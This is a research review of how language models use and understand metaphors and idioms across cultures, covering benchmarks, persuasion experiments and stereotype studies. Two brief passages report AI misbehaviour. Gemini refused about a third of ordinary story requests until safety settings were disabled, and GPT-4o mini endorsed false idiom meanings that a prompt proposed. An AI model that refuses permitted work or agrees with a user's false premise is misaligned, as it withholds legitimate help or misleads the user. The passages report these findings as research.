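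The examples in the prompt strongly affected which metaphor Llama used. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors for other topics, 82% of Llama's completions about time compared it to a river. With three less conventional examples, the share fell to 27%, and no other vehicle exceeded 16%. Pretraining therefore seems to leave a model with several sets of preferences, and later training or a prompt can determine which of them appears. For example, OLMo's base version preferred to compare time to a thief, but the time metaphors that Fortier and colleagues print from its later stages all use rivers.

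Parikh found a similar pattern with one-word answers. Parikh tested several base models, and each already ranked the most common answer across the 105 models above the other leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. At least one popular answer did not fit this pattern. When Parikh asked models to "pick a word", they most often answered "serendipity". A base version of OLMo never gave that answer in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it became the model's most common answer, at 14%. Some favourites may therefore come from fine-tuning.

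Models probably get their preferred vehicles mainly from pretraining, but this doesn't explain why they favour the river. Frequency in the training text does not seem to be a sufficient explanation. Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that frequency alone did not predict the favourites, and Parikh found that the models' top answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. Preferences learned in pretraining also don't necessarily come from human writing, because recent collections of web text include the output of earlier chatbots.

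### Why repetition is not the same as cultural bias

River metaphors appear in more than one culture. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus compared the world to a river, and the *Analects* describe Confucius standing beside one and remarking that everything passes like this, day and night. Readers in many places could understand "time is a river" without help, even if they found it overused. The same image can also express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues counted 49 separate grounds, or points of comparison, among the river metaphors in their 750 answers.

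"Time is money" is much more closely tied to particular societies, as Lakoff and Johnson argued, but few models used it. Currency appeared in 31 of the 750 answers, and in 30 of those it was one item in a list. On this topic, the dominant metaphor is probably one of the safer choices for an international audience.

Varied metaphors can also be biased. A model that compared time to a baseball game, a road trip, a high-school reunion and a Thanksgiving dinner would have a high effective number of vehicles, but all four comparisons would depend on the reader knowing American culture. The rewordings that Schaeffer and colleagues tested might make this worse, since an unexpected image is more likely to depend on local knowledge. Repetition makes the bias more serious when the model's favourite metaphor is culture-specific, as with the clay pot.

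To connect this repetition to cultural bias, researchers would need to show that the repeated images are more typical of some communities than of others. They could ask people in several countries to write metaphors for time in their own languages, without access to chatbots, and check whose metaphors most resemble the ones models use most often. Dong and Yakura made a related comparison among participants who had AI help. Native English speakers wrote the least varied metaphors, followed by non-native speakers who used the AI in English, and those who used it in their own language wrote the most varied. The differences were small (average similarities of 0.442, 0.427 and 0.421), and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory. It also covers only how much the metaphors varied, not which images the writers chose.

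Fortier and colleagues' method could test the cause. Researchers could train a model on copies of an established metaphor from a community with little text online, such as the Hmong comparison of life to a string, and count how many it needs to learn the metaphor. If the model needed as many copies as it did for the sandwich, but only one for equally established English metaphors, then pretraining would be putting that community's imagery at a disadvantage. No such experiment seems to exist yet.

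### AI suggestions and Western style

The evidence of a cultural effect is more direct for people's writing in general. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had only ever lived in one country. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

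The average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the writer's country. With suggestions, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% on all the texts, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails alone. The emails matter because they contained few of the foods, festivals and famous names that would reveal a writer's country.

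The model's suggestions seem to have moved Indian writers' texts toward what Americans wrote unaided about twice as far as they moved American texts toward what Indians wrote unaided. Indian writers took 53% of their text from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans, which could account for some of the difference. The significance tests also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values imply.

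An Indian participant who wrote without the model's suggestions described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps. One who had suggestions still mentioned the lamps, but left out the goddess and wrote about family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". When participants wrote about their favourite food, the model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi and none of the 24 without them did, but three is too few to show that the model changed anyone's choice.

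Agarwal and colleagues measured the style and content of whole texts but did not count metaphors or check where they came from. One essay written with suggestions describes biryani with the stock English phrase "melts in my mouth", but a single example isn't enough to tell whether the suggestions replaced Indian figurative language with American.

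## Tests of models on culture-specific idioms and metaphors

Models also have to handle figurative language already established in a community, for example when a user asks what an idiom means or wants one that fits a sentence. Most tests of this ability give a model human-written expressions and ask it to explain them or pick an answer from a list. Only a few include text that a model wrote around an idiom.

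### Danish expressions with and without English equivalents

Pedersen et al. took 150 figurative expressions, half single words and half idioms, from a Danish dictionary. With the help of British informants, they found that 50 also exist in English, such as "burn all bridges", and 100 do not. They applied a strict standard, classifying *myreflittig* ("ant-diligent") as Danish-only because English speakers say "busy as a bee".

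GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, each explained every expression four times, with the question in Danish and in English, and with and without an example sentence. Both models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Experts in computational linguistics graded the 1,200 explanations from 1 (completely wrong) to 4 (correct and complete). For the explanations produced without an example sentence, two experts agreed closely about which were broadly right, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but less closely on the exact grade (0.63).

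Both models did much better on the expressions that also exist in English. They also did considerably better when given an example sentence, better on idioms than on single words, and slightly better when asked in English instead of Danish.

One of the worst explanations was for the Danish verb *sejle* (to sail). *Hele huset sejler*, "the entire house is sailing", means that the house is a complete mess. GPT-4o mini interpreted the metaphor as describing someone who, like a skilled sailor, handles life's difficulties with control and confidence. The model identified the vehicle (sailing) correctly but supplied the wrong ground (skilful steering instead of chaos), which reversed the connotation. The explanation was fluent and plausible, so a learner of Danish would have had no reason to doubt it and might use the phrase as a compliment.

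### Whether the errors come from English

Pedersen et al. concluded that the models wrongly transferred meanings from English. *Lexical-Semantic Resources as a Culture-Aware Basis for Benchmarking and Evaluation of LLMs* (Norman, Nimb and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, connects the *sejle* error with English phrases such as "smooth sailing". Some other errors also seem to come from English. Danes call a big, heavy book a *mursten* (brick), but GPT-4o mini first described a *mursten* as something fundamental, which sounds like the English "cornerstone" or "building block".

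The difference between the two groups of expressions is weaker evidence than it seems. An expression that Danish shares with English often exists in German, Swedish or French too, so a model could have learned it from any of them. Shared expressions may also be more common in Danish texts, or easier to work out. Someone who has never heard "burn all bridges" can guess that it means there is no way back, but few people would guess that a "sailing" house is untidy. GPT-4o mini could have reached its explanation of *sejle* by combining facts about sailors, without drawing on any English phrase.

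Some errors clearly had other causes. One Danish idiom for being crazy mentions a *fis* (fart) rotating in a cap. Llama changed the word to *fisk* (fish) and invented an old belief about fish that swim around inside caps and become stressed. Sørensen, Nimb and colleagues (2025), in *The Danish Idiom Dataset*, asked GPT-4o mini about *have brød i ovnen*, "to have bread in the oven", which means to be pregnant. It answered that the person is busy with something important, such as a project, even though English has almost the same idiom, "to have a bun in the oven".

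A better test would use expressions that have the same literal meaning in Danish and English but different figurative meanings. For example, a Dane who calls someone a *haj* (shark) means the person is good at something. If models repeatedly gave such expressions their English figurative meaning, transfer from English would be hard to dispute. Researchers could also compare how models handle expressions that Danish shares only with English and equally common ones that it shares only with German. Transfer from English probably explains some of the errors, but the Danish study is much better evidence that the models had a problem than of its cause.

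### Insults that models took as praise

Pedersen et al. also noticed that the models often interpreted derogatory expressions far too positively and missed their sarcasm. The models misjudged the tone of *højpandet* ("with a high brow"), which describes someone who is knowledgeable in an arrogant way; *tågehorn* (foghorn), a person who talks a lot, arrogantly and unclearly; and *en sang fra de varme lande* ("a song from the warm lands"), an evasive reply. They also missed sexual connotations entirely.

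Pedersen et al. observed these errors of tone but did not count them, and they acknowledge that their grades did not capture connotation well. The choice of expressions also makes the pattern hard to interpret. Many were unflattering, including several that reflect the "Law of Jante", a Scandinavian norm against thinking oneself better than others. If most expressions in a test are negative, most mistakes about connotation will be in the positive direction, even if the model doesn't generally favor positive readings. A fair test would include as many compliments as insults and check whether models mistake insults for compliments as often as they mistake compliments for insults.

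### Proverbs and idioms in Arabic

*Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the difference between understanding figurative expressions and using them. It focuses on Egyptian Arabic and tested 22 models, none released after mid-2025. The researchers built a dataset called Kinayat from a 1949 book of Egyptian idioms, and compared these idioms with English proverbs and proverbs from across the Arab world. In one task, models chose between a correct and an incorrect explanation of each expression. In another, they chose which of two idioms belonged in a gap in a sentence.

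With two options, a model that guesses at random will score about 50%. If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus one. The third column of the table applies this formula to the average scores. The results are only rough estimates, because a model may do better than chance on a question without answering it reliably.

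| Task | Average of 22 models | Share known, if models guessed the rest | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of 394 English proverbs | 90.86% | 82% | 96.19% |
| Explanation of 198 Arabic proverbs | 86.57% | 73% | 97.98% |
| Explanation of 325 Egyptian idioms | 76.29% | 53% | 94.15% |
| Explanation of 150 more familiar Egyptian idioms | 78.52% | 57% | 95.33% |
| Choice of the right idiom for a sentence (same 150) | 64.45% | 29% | 84.00% |

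The average scores fall steadily from English proverbs to Egyptian idioms, mostly because of the smaller models. GPT-4o did slightly better on the Arabic proverbs than on the English ones, and only a little worse on the idioms. The sets also differ in length as well as culture. The Egyptian idioms average 2.8 words, compared with 5.2 for the Arabic proverbs and 6.5 for the English ones, so they contain fewer clues. Some of the idioms may also have gone out of use since 1949.

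Even the best models did worse at using idioms than at explaining them. On the 150 familiar idioms, the average score fell by 14.07 percentage points when models had to choose an idiom for a sentence. GPT-4o's score fell by 11 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 85.33%.

### Why knowing the meaning is not enough

An explanation of an idiom usually leaves out much of what a speaker needs to know to use it well, such as how formal or rude it is, which situations it suits, and who can say it to whom. A model could correctly define "kick the bucket" as "die" and still use the phrase in a letter of condolence. Attia and colleagues discuss an Egyptian proverb that warns against selling water in the village of the water-sellers, meaning that one shouldn't try to outsmart experts. A reader can't tell from that explanation whether a junior employee could say it to a manager without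 giving offence.

The idiom *ibn haram*, literally an illegitimate son, is an extreme case. All 22 models chose the correct explanation, but 15 did not choose the idiom for the sentence where it belonged. Those 15 may lack information about when Egyptians use it, or they may have rejected it because it is an insult. A question with only two answer options can't distinguish between these explanations.

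The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tasks had different kinds of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the false explanations using only the correct ones, while a native speaker chose the wrong idioms to be plausible, so the wrong idioms may have been harder to reject. Both idioms might also fit some sentences, which Attia and colleagues could check by giving the same questions to other Egyptians.

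The study also contains more direct evidence about AI-written text, from a step meant only to prepare the test. Attia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each of the 150 idioms with its explanation and asked for a sentence in Egyptian Arabic that used the idiom correctly. A native speaker reviewed the sentences and edited or replaced 77 of them (51.3%). Each prompt explained the idiom, so the problems can't be due to a missing definition.

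The 77 changes included small adjustments to the dialect, complete rewrites and added feminine examples, so not every change corrected a misused idiom. Arabic marks gender in many verbs and pronouns, and none of the sentences that the native speaker left unchanged used the third person feminine. Many examples were about work, with the Arabic word for "work" appearing 29 times and the word for "manager" seven times. As with the clay pot, the problem appears only across many answers. A textbook or language app that used all of these sentences would teach Egyptian idioms mostly through men and offices.

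### Connotation in the Arabic tests

Attia and colleagues measured connotation separately. Three native speakers labelled 150 idioms and 198 proverbs as positive, negative or neutral. All three agreed on 69% of the idioms and 53% of the proverbs, and the researchers tested the models only on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, matching the human label for 85.58% of those idioms and 74.04% of those proverbs.

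The averages for both were close to 50% but are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B scored 21% on the idioms, well below the 33% expected from random guessing, while the much smaller 8B version scored 74%. The larger model may have mishandled the format or repeatedly chosen the same label.

When models received the explanation instead of the idiom, their average score rose to 72%, and the best score was about 90%. Many of the mistakes therefore seem to come from gaps in the models' knowledge of idioms, as with *sejle*. But errors remained even with a clear explanation, and the test used only the easy cases, in which three Egyptians independently gave the same answer. The Egyptians disagreed on almost half the proverbs, so those may not have a single correct label.

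### Limits of multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice score can be too high because a model can pick the right answer without being able to produce it, or by ruling out a bad alternative. Scores also depend on the order of the options. When Attia and colleagues always put the correct explanation of the Arabic proverbs first, 17 of the models averaged 91.95%, compared with 79.65% when it was always second. One small model, Mistral 7B, fell from 93% to 25%. Attia and colleagues therefore randomised the order in their main tests.

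Well-chosen wrong answers make these tests more informative. *MasalBench* (2026) presents 1,000 Persian proverbs in dialogues, each with the correct meaning and three wrong ones: a literal reading, an irrelevant meaning, and a plausible but false meaning. Multilingual models did well overall, and when they made mistakes, they mostly chose the plausible meaning, which is the kind of error a user is least likely to notice.

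Multiple-choice scores can also underestimate how well a model understands idioms. Sørensen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to choose among four definitions for each of 1,000 Danish idioms, and it was right 75.7% of the time. When they reworded the question to avoid terms such as "fixed expression", accuracy fell by about ten points, mainly because the model chose more literal readings. They then asked it to explain 100 of the idioms in its own words, including 75 chosen because it had got them wrong at least once in the multiple-choice test. They judged 73 of the 100 explanations at least nearly correct, so the model must have explained at least 48 of those 75 idioms acceptably. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) tested 13 models on Italian proverbs and similarly found that models could complete a proverb more easily than they could choose among options.

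Open questions also have a weakness, because the model tends to accept whatever they assume. Sørensen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to explain why each of the 100 idioms had a meaning that was in fact false, and it clearly rejected the false meaning only once. For example, Danes say that a poor person "doesn't have salt for an egg". When told that the idiom describes a bad cook, the model agreed and pointed out that salt improves the flavour of eggs. The graders admitted that the confident tone distracted them and that they had at first graded well-argued nonsense too highly. A user who guesses an idiom's meaning and asks a model to explain it could easily have a wrong guess confirmed.

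None of these formats tests how a model handles idioms when the prompt doesn't mention them. To write a wedding speech in Danish, for example, a model must decide whether an idiom is suitable and, if so, choose one from thousands and fit it to the couple and the guests. Testing this would require native speakers to judge complete texts, including those without idioms.

### Newer models and other languages

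More recent models explain proverbs fairly well in many languages. The most recent large study, *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026), collected 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties and tested seven models. Native speakers rated the models' explanations of 310 proverbs, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means "mostly correct". Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.79 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.70, while three small open models scored between 0.24 and 0.31. Neither Gemini 3 Flash nor GPT-5.4 is among the strongest models available in December 2026, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

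The seven models' explanations scored an average of 0.75 for English proverbs, 0.64 for Danish and 0.65 for Egyptian Arabic. Mauritanian Arabic scored 0.22, Hindi 0.17 and Kashmiri 0.10. Each language had only about ten proverbs, so small differences mean little. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so its very low score may be due to a fault in the data.

Chafik and colleagues also asked for an equivalent proverb in another language, which is closer to real use. GPT-5.4 had the most exact matches, but it produced the expected proverb in only 1.4% of cases. Exact matching is much too strict a test, because many proverbs have several equivalents. For a Chinese proverb about not accepting rewards one hasn't earned, the expected French answer was *on n'a rien pour rien* ("you get nothing for nothing"). Gemini 3 Flash answered *on n'a rien sans rien*, an established French saying that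 differs by one word. GPT-5.4 answered *tout salaire mérite travail* ("every wage deserves work"), which is not a French proverb. It looks like a reversal of a real one, *toute peine mérite salaire* ("every effort deserves a wage"). Exact matching counts both answers as wrong, although a French reader would accept the first and probably find the second odd. Measuring how often models invent proverbs would require native speakers to rate the answers.

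Tests on idioms found a similar contrast between recognition and use. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Given an idiom with no context and four possible meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct meaning 95.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 89.3%. In the 12 languages and dialects with the least digital text, they still scored 92.5% and 84.0%.

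Both models did much worse when a sentence used the words literally, as when someone trips and kicks an actual bucket. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly interpreted 98.6% of the figurative uses but only 40.2% of the literal ones. The question's wording may have contributed, since "What does the phrase mean?" can be read as asking for the idiom's usual meaning. But the result also suggests that a model can score well on figurative uses by reproducing a definition, with little use of the rest of the sentence.

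Almheiri and colleagues built their test by having GPT-5 write short dialogues around the idioms, then having native speakers revise the dialogues. The text in Emirati Arabic, Yoruba and Minangkabau (a language of western Sumatra) was almost unusable, and the native speakers rewrote nearly all of it. The researchers did not record how many of the problems involved the idioms, so GPT-5 may simply have written poorly in these languages.

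## Metaphors that pass judgement on people and policies

Even when a model uses a metaphor correctly and the reader understands it, the metaphor may carry a judgement about people or policies that the user never asked for. Psychologists have tested whether such judgements change readers' opinions, with conflicting results. Other researchers have measured how often dehumanising metaphors for immigrants appear on social media. These studies all concern text that people wrote, and the evidence about models' writing is less direct.

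### A judgement the sentence never states

"A flood of migrants reached the border" states only that many people arrived. But floods are destructive, unwelcome and without motives. On Black's account, readers use such shared beliefs about floods to interpret the sentence, so they may conclude that the migrants are dangerous as well as numerous. The metaphor can also suggest a policy. As *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* points out, people build dams to hold back a flood, so a reader who thinks of refugees as a flood may find it natural to put up fences.

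Calling migration a "flood" implies a judgement without stating it, which makes the judgement hard to dispute. If a listener replies "that's not true", the speaker will probably think the listener is disputing the number of migrants. To reject the comparison, the listener has to interrupt the conversation and object to the word "flood". If the speaker had said outright that migrants are a destructive force, listeners would have expected reasons.

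This is different from misreading, since a reader who gets a sense of danger from "flood" has understood the metaphor. It is unclear whether understanding it also changes what the reader thinks should happen.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on this question are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. People wanted to find the source of the virus, stop it from spreading and teach residents how to avoid it. They wanted to capture the beast and then kill or cage it. If readers apply the same ideas to crime, calling it a virus should make them favour social reform, such as better schools, and calling it a beast should make them favour enforcement, such as more police and prisons.

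In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. When the students wrote down what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group and 56% of the virus group proposed enforcement.

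The gap was almost as large (71% and 54%) in a second experiment, in which the two reports differed by only one word. It disappeared in a third, in which people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word, so thinking about beasts was not enough to produce the gap.

The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When participants chose one of four topics to investigate further, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose the police or the prisons. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor from the first sentence to the last, the figures were 31% and 36%, which was not a significant difference. They concluded that an early metaphor influences how readers interpret the sentences that follow, such as the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened". In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they reported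 a similar effect when readers chose from a list of policies.

When participants were asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% to 15% mentioned the metaphor, depending on the experiment, and most pointed to the statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe the metaphor's influence as covert. However, a reader could notice the metaphor, be slightly swayed by it, and still consider 500 murders a more important reason.

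### The failed replications and the reply

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four further experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The researchers added a neutral version of the crime report that began "Crime is a problem", and tested each version with and without the other figurative phrases, in case those were reinforcing the effect. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two involved enforcement.

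The metaphor had no significant effect in any of the four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 Americans, the average score was 1.05 for the beast metaphor, 1.09 for the virus metaphor and 1.10 for the neutral version. Reading about crime changed people's preferences whichever version they read. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards.

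The first three experiments had only about 250 participants each, divided among six versions of the text. Steen and colleagues calculated that samples of this size would detect a small effect less than 30% of the time, so they made the fourth much larger.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that both teams had wrongly counted one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), Americans had rated this policy 59 in an earlier survey but 37 in 2014, so they counted it as reform. They combined data from a new experiment with data from the 350 readers in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who had seen the original beast or virus report. With the new coding, 34.0% of the beast readers and 29.6% of the virus readers put an enforcement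 policy first.

This reanalysis is not very convincing. Under the old coding of the same data, the virus metaphor appeared to increase support for enforcement, so the direction of the effect depends on how one ambiguous policy is coded. A simple comparison of 34.0% with 29.6% also gives a p-value of about 0.16. The published value of 0.041 comes from an automatically selected statistical model that also includes readers' age, sex and politics.

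In another experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky avoided the ambiguous policy by asking 521 people to choose between street patrols and education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group. The published p-value is 0.039, but it comes from a test of whether the share of answers that matched the metaphor differed from half. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, and the true difference could plausibly be between −1 and 16 percentage points.

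### How large the effect is

The table shows the percentage of each group that favoured enforcement. The figures for Steen and colleagues are based on readers' first choices in the largest experiment and use the original coding.

| Experiment | Beast | Virus | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: own proposals, several figurative words | 74% | 56% | +18 |
| Same study: own proposals, one figurative word | 71% | 54% | +17 |
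| Same study: topic to investigate, metaphor first | 40% | 22% | +18 |
| Same study: topic to investigate, metaphor last | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014: five policies | 53% | 55% | −2 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: two policies | 61% | 53% | +8 |

The results seem most consistent with a small effect, perhaps around five percentage points, or possibly none. The original 18 points is probably an overestimate, but the German-language study reports a successful replication, so it is too early to dismiss the effect altogether. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky noted that the metaphor mattered more than whether a reader was a Republican. But in their two-policy experiment, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, nearly three times the difference between the two metaphors.

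Metaphors don't always persuade people more than literal explanations do. In *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, Flusberg, Mackey and Semino (2024) had 301 Americans read answers to five common questions about vaccines. About a third read literal answers. The others read answers with an extended metaphor, such as the body as a castle defended by archers, or a vaccine as a raincoat that keeps out most of the rain. Average attitudes to vaccines rose from 4.98 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale, by about the same amount with and without metaphors. Every participant read some answers, so part of the increase may have come from filling in the same questionnaire twice.

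The metaphors did affect how people passed on the information. When participants wrote an explanation for a friend, those who had read metaphors used about 18% more words, and 27% of those who had read the raincoat metaphor repeated it. A metaphor that a chatbot uses often could therefore spread well beyond its original readers, whether or not it persuades them.

The vaccine metaphors were meant to explain something, so they are weak evidence about the effects of hostile ones. *When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) reviews several experiments on hostile metaphors for immigrants. In some, animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration and water metaphors increased support for a border wall. In another, comparing immigrants to animals or vermin increased support for privately run detention centres, but only among participants who were already prejudiced against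 Latinos. However, one researcher found that animal and war metaphors reduced support for anti-immigration policies, perhaps because readers noticed the extreme language and examined the argument more critically. If so, a familiar word such as "wave" could influence some readers more than an obvious insult such as "vermin".

### Dehumanising metaphors in posts about immigration

Mendelsohn and Budak also measured how often Americans use such metaphors. They chose seven kinds of vehicle that earlier research had found in immigration debates: animals, vermin, parasites, physical pressure, water, commodities and war. They gave each post a two-part score for each kind.

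For the first part, a language model lists the metaphors in the post and assigns each to a kind of vehicle. The score for each kind is the number of metaphors of that kind divided by the natural logarithm of one more than the post's word count. A six-word post with one water metaphor scores 1 / ln 7, or 0.51. A short post scores higher than a long one with the same number of metaphors, but the logarithm keeps the difference moderate.

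The second part is meant to capture posts that suggest a comparison without using an obvious metaphorical word. Mendelsohn and Budak wrote 104 short sentences, such as "they flood in" for water and "they hunt them down" for animals. They averaged the embeddings of the sentences for each vehicle and took the cosine similarity between that average and the post's embedding. If the similarity for the six-word post were 0.30, its total water score would be 0.81.

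To check the scores, the researchers had about eight Americans rate each of 1,600 posts. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a metaphor. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 between the two researchers. When a post counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of its raters said so, the GPT-4o scores ranked a random metaphorical post above a random non-metaphorical one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With an 80% threshold, the figure rose to 87%. The scores are therefore better at finding obvious metaphors than subtle ones, and are more reliable when averaged over many posts than when used to judge a single post.

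Mendelsohn and Budak applied the method to 400,000 American tweets from 2018 and 2019. Conservative authors scored higher than liberal ones for all seven kinds of vehicle, and the gap was widest for war and water. More extreme conservatives also scored higher than moderate ones for all seven. Among liberals, those further to the left scored lower for water and commodities but higher for animals, vermin and parasites.

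The posts themselves make the liberal result less surprising. Mendelsohn and Budak read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each kind of vehicle. Some writers simply used the metaphor, as in a "wave" of migrants. Others quoted politicians who had called immigrants rats in order to condemn them, complained that the authorities "hunt them like animals", or aimed the insult at an opponent, such as Melania Trump, whom one called a "blood sucker". All of these uses score as dehumanising metaphors. Mendelsohn and Budak argue that even sympathetic uses help to make such comparisons seem acceptable, but a high score doesn't show that the writer is hostile to immigrants.

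Tweets with more animal, vermin or parasite metaphor received more retweets, especially when the author was liberal. Only parasite metaphors were associated with significantly more likes, and commodity metaphors were associated with fewer. Water metaphors were associated with higher engagement for conservatives and lower engagement for liberals. The analysis adjusted for factors such as the author's number of followers, but Mendelsohn and Budak do not claim that the metaphors caused the retweets. An angry post about children in cages, for example, might spread because of the news it contains.

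### Different judgements from the same kind of vehicle

Otmakhova and colleagues, who compared "flood" with "tide" and showed that water metaphors can differ in connotation, looked for such differences in the same collection of tweets. They trained a model to label each metaphor with a semantic frame, the general type of situation a word describes, such as hunting or filling. They then identified the frames that liberals or conservatives used unusually often compared with the other side.

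Conservatives' distinctive animal metaphors included a "swarm" of migrants, a rats' "nest" and immigrants who get their "paws" on benefits. Liberals' included hunting and the complaint that the authorities treat families like animals. One liberal tweet about ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, read "ICE agents are predators, undocumented immigrants are prey". "Swarm" and "prey" both compare immigrants to animals, but "swarm" presents them as a threat and "prey" as victims. The tweet also compares the agents to animals, and its harshest judgement is of them.

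War metaphors differed in a similar way. Conservatives mostly wrote of an "invasion" by immigrants, while liberals described an "assault" or "crackdown" by the authorities. Some of the examples may not be metaphors, since immigration officers do carry out raids, and a tweet accusing Mexican police of trying to "drown families" could be meant literally. Still, the pattern shows that a reviewer needs to check whom a metaphor describes as well as which word it uses.

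### Stereotypes in stories that models write

A direct test would be to ask models repeatedly for neutral paragraphs about migration, disability or illness, and record who each metaphor describes and what it implies about them. Researchers have come closer to this with gender and sexuality, but they measured stereotypes in stories rather than metaphors. If models treat groups differently in those stories when the request gives no reason to, that makes biased metaphors more plausible but doesn't establish that models write them.

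In the larger study, *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 16 models for short bedtime stories in English, varying the storyteller, the family's country of origin and whether the listener was a daughter or a son. They analysed almost 63,000 stories by counting words from psychologists' lists. After adjusting for other prompt details, they found that stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency, such as ambition and independence, and 6.7% fewer about communion, such as warmth and care. The balance shifted in this direction in all 15 models with enough usable stories, and the shift was statistically significant in 14.

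Agency words made up about 35 of every 1,000 words in stories for sons and 32 in stories for daughters. A parent would be unlikely to notice this difference, which is less than half a word in a 150-word story. The counts include words about every character in the story, and they matched human reviewers' judgements better for some qualities than for others.

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, studied how models describe characters in stories. They tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2 model in August 2024, so the results may not apply to current models. They switched off the safety settings because Gemini had refused about a third of the requests. The models tended to describe women in terms of warmth and men in terms of competence. Stories about nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters often focused on hardship. In one,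 "whispers and sideways glances" followed a nonbinary character, and in another, a bisexual character's neighbours called them "a threat to the village's morals".

These stories are sympathetic to their characters, as the liberal tweets about "prey" were to immigrants. Ostrow and Lopez object that the stories make suffering seem like the most typical part of these people's lives. A single-word metaphor could do the same. One of the words that most distinguished GPT-3.5's texts about nonbinary people was "beacon", which is probably figurative, as in "a beacon of hope". That would compliment the character, but also present them as an inspiration to others when the user had asked only for a description. Ostrow and Lopez did not examine how the model used the word.

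## How readers from different backgrounds understand the same expression

A reader who notices the threat in "swarm" or the sympathy in "prey" has understood the metaphor as its writer meant it. Readers with a different language, occupation or upbringing may give the same word a different meaning, sometimes the opposite one. Researchers have studied such misreadings in similes, lectures, idioms and medical phrases produced by people. The results show what kinds of expression are misunderstood, but not how often readers misunderstand metaphors from a language model.

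### Vehicles in seven languages

For *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023), Kabra, Liu and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian, Javanese, Kannada, Sundanese, Swahili and Yoruba to write figurative sentences that other speakers of their language would easily understand. They wrote the sentences in pairs that began the same way but had very different meanings. In one sample pair from the instructions, one sentence compared a surgeon to a lumberjack and the other compared the surgeon to a ballet dancer. Other fluent speakers checked the sentences. The resulting collection, MABL (Metaphors Across Borders and Languages), contains 6,366 expressions.

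To compare the languages, Kabra and colleagues translated the sentences into English and used a program to extract the vehicles. Apart from pronouns, only six vehicles appeared in every language: sky, ocean, sun, fire, ant and day. Many of the others were local. Hindi writers mentioned samosas, Swahili writers mentioned baobab trees, and Yoruba writers mentioned Muhammadu Buhari, Nigeria's president at the time.

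Kabra and colleagues measured the overlap between languages with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets combined. For example, writers in one language might use the sun, an ant, a dosa and tamarind, while writers in another use the sun, an ant, a baobab and cloves. The sets share two of six different items, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Scores range from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The highest score in the study was 0.095, for Hindi and Kannada, two Indian languages from different families. The lowest was 0.031, for Yoruba and English, which the researchers included for comparison.

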